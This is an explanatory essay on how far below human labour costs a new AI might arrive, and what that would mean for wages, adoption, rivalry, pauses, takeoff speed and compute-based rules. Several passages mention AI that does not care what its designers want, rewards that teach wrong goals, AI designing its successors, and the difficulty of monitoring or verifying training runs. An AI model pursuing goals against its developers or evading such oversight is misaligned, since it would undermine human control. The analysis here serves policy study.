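If a new method arrived far below the cost of human labour, many copies could start work at once, and Sandberg thought a dramatic economic shift would then be likely. With a threshold of $1 million a copy,

copies = overshoot × budget ÷ $1 million

A billion dollars therefore pays for one copy at an overshoot of 0.001, a thousand copies at an overshoot of 1, and a million at an overshoot of 1,000. One copy would be a scientific achievement with no noticeable effect on the labour market. A thousand copies could staff a medium-sized company but would not save it anything on wages. A million copies would match the workforce of a small country, and at $1,000 each, almost any business could afford a few.

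The same money can instead buy speed, to the extent that each copy's computation can be divided among processors. A thousand copies at human speed need about as much hardware as ten that think a hundred times as fast, and either group does a thousand years of thinking in a year. Suppose a project takes a thousand years of work, including a ten-year chain of steps that each depend on the last. The thousand slow copies need at least ten years, while the ten fast ones finish in about one. This advantage disappears if the chain consists mostly of waiting for experiments.

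### What a heavy tail does to a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives overshoot a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. About two-thirds of the probability then lies between 0.001 and 1,000.

| Percentile | Overshoot | Copies for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 0.00001 | a hundredth of a copy |
| 25th | 0.009 | 9 |
| 50th | 1 | 1,000 |
| 75th | 110 | 110,000 |
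| 95th | 86,000 | 86 million |
| 99th | 9.5 million | 9.5 billion |

For a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of s orders of magnitude,

mean = 10^(1.15 × s²)

With s at 3, the mean overshoot is about 2 × 10¹⁰. With an overshoot that large, a billion dollars would pay to run more than 2,000 copies for every person alive, but the chance of reaching it is only about 1 in 3,600. Half of the mean comes from overshoots above 5 × 10²⁰, which have a probability of about one in 400 billion. Nobody knows enough about brains or computers to estimate a probability that small.

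The mean also depends heavily on the spread, s, which is itself a guess. Raising s from 2 to 4 raises the mean from about 40,000 to about 3 × 10¹⁸, but raises the 75th percentile only from 22 to 500. Reporting percentiles therefore gives readers much more stable figures than reporting the mean.

The economic effect of an overshoot also has a ceiling, because an employer who pays $100 for a piece of work can't save more than $100 on it. An overshoot of 10 saves 90%, an overshoot of 1,000 saves 99.9%, and an overshoot of a trillion saves hardly any more. If overshoots below 1 save nothing, the expected saving in this forecast is 44% of the wages for that work, and almost none of that comes from the extreme tail.

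Cheap labour would also lead buyers to use more of it, so the effect would go beyond savings on existing wages. A forecaster can allow for this by capping overshoot at the level beyond which the economy has no chips, energy or useful work for more copies. The mean overshoot is about 1,200 with a cap of 10,000, and about 33,000 with a cap of a million. The forecaster therefore needs to state and justify the cap.

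*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses scenarios and percentiles to estimate a related quantity, the economic growth implied by AI investment. Capital spending by five large technology companies rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, and Wachter and Wachter estimate that it will reach $1.09 trillion in 2027. They calculate that productivity in the AI sector would have to rise about 2.7-fold for this investment to break even. In their scenarios, the economy grows by an extra 5 to 58 percentage points by 2030, depending on how many more jumps of that size follow. For 2050, even in the mildest scenario, the 90th percentile for extra growth is 58 points, nearly twice the expected 30. These figures depend on investors' expectations, which could be wrong.

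### The price of machine labour

A copy that is cheap to build may still be expensive to hire. If it needs $1,000 of hardware that lasts three years, it costs about 4 cents an hour. The $1 million threshold corresponds to $38 an hour. While there is only enough hardware for a few copies, employers will bid the rent up towards $38, and the hardware's owners will keep most of the difference. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) similarly finds that computing hardware may earn very high returns at first. Once there is enough of it, it earns the same as any other capital, though this may take a long time.

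At first, there would be few copies compared with the number of human workers. Shulman treats one H100 as roughly comparable to a human brain in the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. If each of the world's 20 million H100s ran one copy around the clock, the copies would do as much work as 84 million people on forty-hour weeks, or about 2% of the world's workers. That would hardly affect wages if the copies were spread across the whole economy, but it could overwhelm a single profession. Shulman expects a rush to manufacture chips, which buyers would use first for the most lucrative intellectual work.

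*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the economy, can be used to estimate how much such a scramble would raise chip prices. Adding I units to a stock of K units of ordinary capital costs I + aI²/(2K), where a is a number of years, and the model treats chips similarly. If a is one year and buyers try to add ten times the existing stock in a year, they pay six times the normal price per unit, which reduces an overshoot of 1,000 to about 170 for them.

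The cost of energy could be negligible or prohibitive. Most emulations in Sandberg's simulation use far more power than a brain, and some need more than the world's electricity production. Shulman considers the opposite case, in which AI needs only the brain's 20 watts, which would cost a fifth of a cent an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. He estimates that capturing 5 to 10% of the sunlight reaching the Earth would supply about a million watts per person, enough for 50,000 such minds each. He values their work at more than $50 billion a year per person at today's wages, but so much extra labor would lower wages.

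### Wages

As AI copies become plentiful, their price sets the wage for the work they replace. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) describes a transition in which people and AI do the same work side by side, and it sets the wage for that work equal to the price of AI. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds a similar limit in the long run, when nobody will pay a person more than the cost of the computing that could do the same work. If the work takes one H100 at $3 an hour, the hourly wage can't stay above $3, and if it takes a hundred, the limit is $300. A 1,000-fold overshoot would therefore cut a $100 hourly wage to 10 cents, unless demand raised the price of computing.

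Wages need not fall if AI can do only some of the tasks. Suppose AI does half of all tasks, supplying ten times as much labour as the whole human workforce, and people move freely into the other half. The tasks are complements, which means having more of one makes the others more valuable. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one task can stand in for another, with 0 meaning not at all. With GATE's value of 0.61, wages rise to about 3.5 times their original level, because human work is now scarce relative to AI work. But someone who can't leave the automated half competes directly with AI and earns 8% of the old wage.

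If AI then learns the other half too, everyone's wage falls back to its original level in this example. Korinek and Suh find that wages collapse when automation is complete, whereas Restrepo finds that total wages stay at least as high as they were before any automation. The example helps to reconcile these results, which seem to conflict, because the collapse can start from a much higher level than wages had before automation. In one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, wages also collapse after a sudden burst of automation, then recover as capital accumulates and the remaining human tasks become scarce again.

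Restrepo argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so a competitive economy must pay them at least that much. This assumes that people and computing are the only scarce resources. If AI companies bid up the price of land or energy, workers in the zone could no longer afford to produce as before. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, add that today's economy is already partly automated, so a comparison with an economy that has no automation doesn't show that today's workers will gain. Even if wages don't fall, labour's share of income tends to zero in Restrepo's model as computing grows without limit.

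How suddenly wages change depends on whether computing or an algorithm is the last thing AI needs to do a task. Large overshoots occur when computing is already abundant and the algorithm is missing, and in that case employers adopt AI as soon as it works. In Restrepo's model, employment in the newly automated task then drops at once. Wages may jump up or down while workers with that skill still have other tasks to move to, but they drop when AI takes over the last of those tasks.

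### Between arrival and adoption

Cheap copies of an AI may still go unused if people have to check their work. *The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) models AI as a coworker that takes up some of a person's time and attention. Suppose an accountant can write a report in four hours but needs five to instruct an AI and correct its draft. The accountant won't use the AI even if it is free, so cutting its price from $1 to a tenth of a cent changes nothing. If supervision takes only one hour, the accountant can produce four reports in the time one used to take, but a further price cut doesn't increase that number.

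In this model, small improvements in AI can greatly increase the number of uses once supervising it becomes worthwhile, and many workers go through a stage of using AI for only part of a job. Even with a millionfold overshoot, adoption could therefore be slow until AI needed less checking. Shulman expects companies run entirely by AI to drive out those that rely on people for decisions. Such companies would avoid the limit on supervision, but their owners would need AI reliable enough to work unsupervised.

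### Tasks that AI can't do

A more fundamental objection to a dramatic shift is that the remaining human tasks will hold back output, however cheap the automated ones become. For example, people once worked as "computers", doing arithmetic that machines now do for almost nothing. Shulman points out that the economy now uses billions of times as much calculation as it did then, but doesn't produce billions of times those workers' wages. Historically, each doubling of computing has raised the computer industry's revenue by about 15%.

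GATE calculates the number of "digital workers" on a task by dividing the computing assigned to it by the computing needed to match one person. A larger overshoot means more digital workers for the same money, but only on tasks that AI can do. If a is the share of tasks automated and σ is the elasticity of substitution, an unlimited number of digital workers can multiply the economy's total labour input by at most

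(1 − a)^(−1/(1−σ))

when people can move freely to the remaining tasks. If they can't move at all, the exponent is −σ/(1−σ). The table uses σ = 0.61.

| Tasks automated | Most that labour input can grow, workers move freely | Workers can't move |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 50% | 5.9-fold | 3.0-fold |
| 90% | 370-fold | 37-fold |
| 99% | 130,000-fold | 1,300-fold |

These limits don't depend on overshoot. With half of the tasks automated and free movement, digital workers equal to ten times the human workforce raise labour input 4.3-fold. A hundred times as many digital workers raise it only 5.8-fold. Output would grow by less than labour input until factories, machines and other capital caught up.

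Shulman replies that arithmetic is a poor guide to AI that can replace people broadly. Doubling a country's population roughly doubles its output once capital has adjusted, because people supply every kind of labour. As AI becomes able to do more kinds of work, adding computing should have an effect closer to that of adding people. Restrepo argues that some human work may not be a bottleneck, which is another reason for optimism about growth. People could remain the live performers, for example, without preventing the rest of the economy from growing.

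The objection is therefore strongest for a narrow capability. A faithful emulation could do any mental work its original could do, so after an overshoot in emulation the main bottlenecks would be physical work, materials and other scarce resources. Robots might eventually do the physical work. Korinek and Suh find that resources in fixed supply, such as minerals, could still stop growth and deepen the fall in wages.

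### Cheaper copies and more capable ones

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies similar mathematics to AI research rather than the whole economy. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is AI's output per unit of computing on those tasks. Overshoot mainly concerns efficiency, because it measures how little computing a copy of an AI needs for the tasks it can do.

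Greater efficiency and a wider range of tasks cannot substitute for each other. If AI can do half of the tasks, no increase in efficiency can raise research output more than 5.9-fold, as in the table above. If AI can do nearly every task but supplies only as much labour as the human researchers, output can at most double. Giving AI more tasks then only divides the same computing among more of them.

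Tadepalli asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed amount of computing and a fixed number of human researchers. Ideas get harder to find, so each advance takes more research than the last. For progress to accelerate, each doubling of cumulative research must more than double both AI's efficiency and the limit imposed by human-only tasks. Tadepalli calls the number of doublings gained per doubling of research the "returns", so both returns must exceed 1.

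Efficiency has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first rate by the logarithm of the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07, which is barely enough. The capability estimate uses METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. This gives capability returns of 3.45.

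All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations from plausible ranges.

| Returns above 1 | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Tadepalli stresses that 49% is the share of draws from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, not the probability of runaway progress. Different ranges would give a different share. The more robust result is that efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. The four estimates of that rate range from 9% to 3.2-fold a year.

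A large overshoot at arrival would be a one-time jump in efficiency. It could raise research output immediately, up to the limit set by human-only tasks, but progress would keep accelerating only if both returns stayed above 1 afterwards. In the model, people always do some of the research, so it can't describe a breakthrough that automates all of it. The model also omits the need for computing to run experiments, which could slow progress even if AI researchers were abundant.

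### When the first copies cost more than people

If the overshoot is below 1, adoption starts with the highest-paid work and spreads as prices fall. Suppose AI can do many jobs equally well for $1,000 an hour. At first it is worth using only to replace people who earn more than that. Shulman says these include some top executives, financiers and new researchers at OpenAI. The table shows how long other workers would remain cheaper than AI if its price fell fivefold a year, near the low end of recent estimates, or by only 30% a year.

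| Hourly wage | Overshoot at arrival | Price falls fivefold a year | Price falls 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 | no wait | no wait |
| $100 | 0.1 | 1.4 years | 6.5 years |
| $20 | 0.02 | 2.4 years | 11 years |

Jobs also differ in how much computing it takes to automate them. The order of automation depends on the wages saved per unit of computing, so AI could take over a simple $20-an-hour task before a difficult $1,000-an-hour one. When computing is the limiting factor in Restrepo's model, workers leave each automated task gradually and wages change without sudden jumps. Wages can still fall for a while, but workers have more time to move to other work.

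The wait could be much longer for some tasks. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of jobs that computer vision could already do, which found that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. At that rate, a task that takes twenty years to become affordable starts out costing about a million times too much. Part of the reason may be that a specialised system has too few users in any one company to spread its development cost. Thompson and colleagues expect that automating some tasks will require better AI, while automating others will require cheaper computing.

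## Warning time, rivalry and control of a cheap breakthrough

Governments and employers can prepare for a cheap new capability only if they see it coming, and that depends largely on which ingredient arrives last. If hardware comes last, someone can usually demonstrate the method on a smaller scale, or at a higher price, before it becomes affordable. In Sandberg's example, if hardware is holding back brain emulation, there is plenty of warning because researchers can emulate small animals' brains long before anyone can afford enough computing for a human brain.

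A mouse has about 70 million neurons and a person about 86 billion, so a human emulation needs roughly 1,200 times as much computing. On a fixed budget, the wait between the two is 15 years if computing gets ten times cheaper every five years, and 31 to 49 years at the slower recent pace. At the faster pace, a mouse emulation by a million-dollar project would give 15 years' notice if budgets stayed the same, but a billion-dollar project could emulate a human about five months after the mouse. Emulations of small animals therefore give long notice only if somebody has already spent heavily on them.

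An expensive first version also provides warning time. If its overshoot is 0.001, that time is about three to four years at the recent rate of decline in AI prices.

If knowledge comes last, there may be no such demonstration. Sandberg warns that a breakthrough in neuroscience could come suddenly, after a long period without visible progress has convinced most people that the field isn't worth watching. For example, hardware has been sufficient to emulate a roundworm for about forty years and nobody has done it accurately, but that record would look much the same whether success were one year away or fifty.

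Scanning may give the warning of human emulation that neuroscience doesn't. If researchers learned this year to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure, they could test the method on a fly, but mapping a human brain would still cost about 10,000 times too much per neuron. Sandberg notes that scanning coming last could create a different problem, because a few scanned brains might become the templates for many emulations.

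### Making a late arrival less sudden

Shulman and Sandberg concluded that human-level AI is likely to have more sudden effects if it arrives late, because hardware keeps getting cheaper while the software is missing. They found it hard to argue coherently for an arrival that is both late and smooth. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg worried that most societies would be unprepared for a sudden arrival, that there would be little time to make the AI docile, and that developers would have an incentive to neglect safety in order to be first.

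One remedy is to find the missing software sooner, but Sandberg thought this was presumably very hard, since otherwise somebody would have done it. Another is to develop brain emulation quickly, while hardware still limits it. This could fail if neuroscience stalls, because emulation would then also arrive late and cheap. Governments could also slow hardware progress, though Sandberg asked who would want to.

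The delay formula allows a rough comparison between finding the idea sooner and slowing hardware progress. Suppose the idea comes 20 years after the hardware it needs, and computing gets ten times cheaper every five years. The overshoot is then 10,000. Finding the idea five years sooner lowers this to 1,000, while halving the pace of hardware progress lowers it to 100 and leaves the full 20 years for preparation. Hardware progress has already slowed by at least half without anyone choosing it, and at the recent pace a 20-year wait gives an overshoot of only 18 to 100.

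The remaining option is to build institutions that can cope with a surprise. Sandberg mentions incentives that limit arms races and the spread of the technology, and researchers who recognise the risk. But most groups would not anticipate the breakthrough, and few have much reason to maintain elaborate protections against something that seems unlikely. Measures that are useful anyway, such as better security at data centres, would probably last longer than ones intended only for a surprise.

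### Who gains

A large overshoot lets the first owner run many copies of the system, but it also makes the capability cheaper for everyone else to reach. The table assumes that the leader has $1 billion of hardware and keeps the method secret for three months.

| Overshoot | Leader's copies | Work done in three months | A rival's cost for one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 3 months | $1 billion |
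| 1 | 1,000 | 250 years | $1 million |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 250,000 years | $1,000 |

Once the method leaks, the overshoot no longer affects the leader's share of the copies. A company with 5% of the world's AI chips can run 5% of the copies, whether a copy costs $1,000 or $1. The overshoot still determines how much work the leader did before the leak and how many others can afford to run copies.

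How long the lead lasts depends on what rivals have to steal or rediscover. If training is expensive, a rival who learns the method still has to pay for a training run or steal the finished model. The algorithm Byrnes expects would be cheap to train as well as to run, so a description of it might let a small research group catch up within months.

Companies already keep secrets for this reason. When METR reviewed Anthropic's rate of progress in 2026, the company removed details of what was driving it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, but accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. Such secrecy can slow the spread of a breakthrough while shortening the public's warning time. The blogger thezvi,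 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the underlying rate of progress hadn't changed.

A short lead can be decisive if the leader uses it to improve the AI. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) describe the hypothesis of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems able to do AI research design their own successors and greatly accelerate progress. Suppose the leader has 5% of the world's chips and a three-month lead. If efficiency doubles every six months, the lead makes the leader's AI 1.4 times as efficient as its rivals' AI, far less than the rivals' combined 19-fold advantage in chips. If efficiency doubles every two weeks, the lead makes it about 90 times as efficient. The two advantages balance at a doubling time of about three weeks, assuming that the leader's improvements stay secret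 and both sides then improve at the same rate.

The first owner keeps control if it has most of the chips, or if it improves the system much faster than rivals can copy it. It loses control if the secret leaks early and others have most of the computing power. It also loses control, however the computing power is divided, if a single copy can do serious harm, because running a million copies doesn't let it stop someone else from running one.

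### Would a pause make the jump larger?

Some people oppose pausing AI because hardware would pile up in the meantime. They argue that if developers instead keep building the best AI they can, each new system will need much of the available computing power, so no breakthrough can suddenly produce thousands of copies. The forum post *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* tries to make the strongest case for an early, gradual arrival of AGI, and reports that the case was better than its writers had expected.

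Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI built with present methods would probably kill everyone, reply in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*. They expect intelligence to have thresholds. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual across generations, but too fast for other animals to adapt to. An AI that at first needs much of the world's computing power might be clever enough to find better algorithms and chip designs, and a thousand faster and smarter systems could soon follow. Yudkowsky and Soares think there is plenty of room for such gains, because a modern data centre uses as much power as a small city, while a person uses only as much as a large light bulb.

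This reply weakens the case for racing, but it doesn't show that a pause is harmless. An AI that crosses a threshold after a pause could still have more hardware available than one that crosses it today. The other point about hardware is harder to answer, because it doesn't depend on a threshold. If training takes most of the computing, the training hardware becomes free to run copies as soon as the system is finished, so racing produces an overhang too.

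Much of the disagreement depends on what the pause covers. Suppose governments ban large training runs for two years but allow everything else. At the recent pace, computing would get only 1.3 to 1.6 times cheaper over that time. But if algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, the computing needed to train a system of a given ability would fall 36-fold. Most of the jump after the ban would come from algorithms, although researchers who couldn't test their ideas in large runs would probably find fewer improvements.

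A pause could also limit chip production. Demand for better AI could then no longer add to the stock of chips, and existing ones would gradually wear out. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider the supply chain for AI chips narrow enough to monitor. But the limit would have to cover more than AI chips. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that before ChatGPT's release in 2022, factories were already making nearly 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games. They could easily switch to AI, and the world's AI computing capacity has since grown about a thousandfold. If Byrnes is right that a gaming card is enough, limits on AI chips alone would achieve little.

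A pause that increases the overshoot may still be worthwhile if safety research makes progress in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares's main objection to racing is that nobody knows how to make an AI reliably care about what its designers want, and that building more AIs sooner doesn't solve this. A pause without progress on that problem would lead to a larger jump later with no benefit to justify it.

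### Will a slightly worse version come first?

Christiano expects AI to have large effects before it becomes extremely powerful, because a slightly worse version of a useful thing is usually easier to make. Developers who want an AI that can learn any task would accept a slow or expensive one, so the first would probably overshoot little. In a published conversation (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he predicted that coding assistants would start out poor and improve steadily. He also expected that when AI first contributed as much as people in a field, its contribution would take about a year to double, rather than weeks.

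Yudkowsky agrees that there will be precursors but doubts that they will matter much. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions, and the Wright brothers did not first build a prototype that flew at a fifth of the speed. A nuclear reactor, where each generation of neutrons produces the next, is another example of a small change having a large effect. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, fewer than one in 20,000 remain after 10,000 generations, but if it produces 1.001, there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start. Raising the average by a fifth of a percent therefore multiplies the final number of neutrons by nearly 500 million.

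Christiano answers that AI should overtake human researchers when it improves AI about as fast as they do, so he sees no reason to expect it to start out enormously faster. The reactor example is consistent with this. At a multiplication factor of 1.001, the number of neutrons takes about 700 generations to double, and someone measuring the growth could see it begin. Whether there is time to react depends on how long a generation lasts and how quickly the design keeps improving.

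Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about what evolution implies for AI. Yudkowsky takes the step from chimpanzees to humans as proof that a small change in design can produce a huge range of new abilities. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI companies are trying to make their systems useful and should find such changes early. This is a good reason to expect fewer neglected improvements, but it doesn't apply to changes that are hard to find even for people who are looking.

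Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains why it matters for planning whether AI arrives gradually or suddenly. If it arrives gradually, people have time to test systems slightly below human level and to involve governments, but no single actor controls the outcome. If it arrives suddenly, all the safety work has to be ready beforehand, and whoever has the first AI controls what happens, provided rivals are slow to copy it. Christiano expects a gradual arrival but gives a fast one a probability of about a third.

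Several observations could help to separate the two views.

- **The computing needed for a fixed task.** Christiano proposed tracking how fast it falls. A steady decline as AI passes the cost of human work would support Christiano, while a sudden hundredfold drop on a task that many companies were already working on would support Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thought this worth measuring but not obviously relevant. The fall in AI prices so far looks more like what Christiano expects.
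- **The speed of AI research.** Christiano expects AI to double the speed of the whole field, then perhaps to double it again after six months and again after three. thezvi reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3, and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. This is close to Christiano's first doubling, but at one company. A jump from here to a doubling time of days would favour Yudkowsky.
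- **Economic growth.** Christiano expects world output to double within four years, which takes growth of 19% a year, before it ever doubles within one. Yudkowsky expects regulation and slow adoption to hide AI's progress from such figures until very late, so an absence of growth wouldn't settle much.

Forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad provide a small test. In 2021 Christiano put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal level by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. AI did reach that level by then, and Christiano had written in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that this might raise his chance of a sudden arrival from 30% to 50%. If the medal was twice as likely under a sudden arrival, Bayes' rule gives 46%, so the increase he suggested was about the right size. But Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the five problems the AIs solved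 were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was far beyond anything it had solved. Christiano had also warned that little money had gone into this area, so the result was weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields.

More recent evidence partly supports each of them. OpenAI has published its models' log-perplexity, which is essentially their pretraining loss, on a fixed sample of company code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, followed by sharp gains in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.80. At around 0.76, models began consistently solving mathematics problems that had long been open. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know which, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite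 até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Small changes in a technical measure can therefore bring large and unpredictable changes in what a model can do, as Yudkowsky argues. But the new abilities aren't necessarily cheap when they first appear, and so far the hardest ones have usually been expensive.

The two views differ most about a kind of AI that nobody has built. Yudkowsky accepts that useful translators and coding assistants may come first, so their success can't refute him. Evidence that could settle the disagreement may appear only when it is too late to change plans.

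### Rules based on computing

Rules that use training compute as a stand-in for danger become less effective as models need less compute to reach a given ability. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, then in about 15 months it will take fewer than 10²⁵ operations to match a model that takes 10²⁶ today.

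Verifying an international agreement becomes harder for the same reason. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips do and shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. The table shows this for a run that now takes 10²⁶ operations, assuming the price and speed of an H100 stay constant. The last column gives the share of a million H100s' yearly computation that the run would use.

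| Years from now | Cost of the run | Chips needed for 100 days | Share of chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $210 million | 29,000 | 0.8% |
| 1 | $35 million | 4,800 | 0.13% |
| 2 | $5.8 million | 800 | 0.02% |
| 3 | $1 million | 134 | 0.004% |

Inspectors would at first have to account for more than 99.2% of the chips' time, and three years later for more than 99.996%. The sixfold annual rate is very uncertain, but even at a threefold rate the run would need only about 1,100 chips after three years.

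One of Scher and Thiergart's more promising ideas would have the same problem. Inspectors could require fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still answer users in text but couldn't efficiently take part in a large training run spread over many groups. But after three years of sixfold improvement, a single group could do the whole run in about 105 days.

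Compute is also a poor basis for ranking models when developers change methods. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's finding that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. In November 2026 Pachocki instead proposed limits based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would not cross until they could monitor AI behaviour better. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he did not specify a first limit. A METR researcher quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* thought perplexity was much better than raw compute for setting limits, because much of the acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently.

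However, perplexity does not reflect the later stages of training. According to IT之家, Kaplan objected that a limit on pretraining loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. The limit could also push developers towards reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model the wrong goals. Kaplan would combine several checks, including tests of the finished model's abilities, outside auditors working inside companies, and a delay before developers use a new model to build its successor.

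Developers would also have to accept any such limit. The White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is only "morally binding", in Donald Trump's words, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. An agreement among the largest companies could still work well if hardware limits when the breakthrough arrives, since few others could afford the first system.

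Chip inspections under an agreement would work badly for a cheap method found by a small group, which might never sign the agreement or own enough chips to be inspected. Scher and Thiergart also recommend interviews and whistleblower programmes, which can reveal many kinds of violation. If a breakthrough runs on a handful of chips, the only warning may come from people who know about it.
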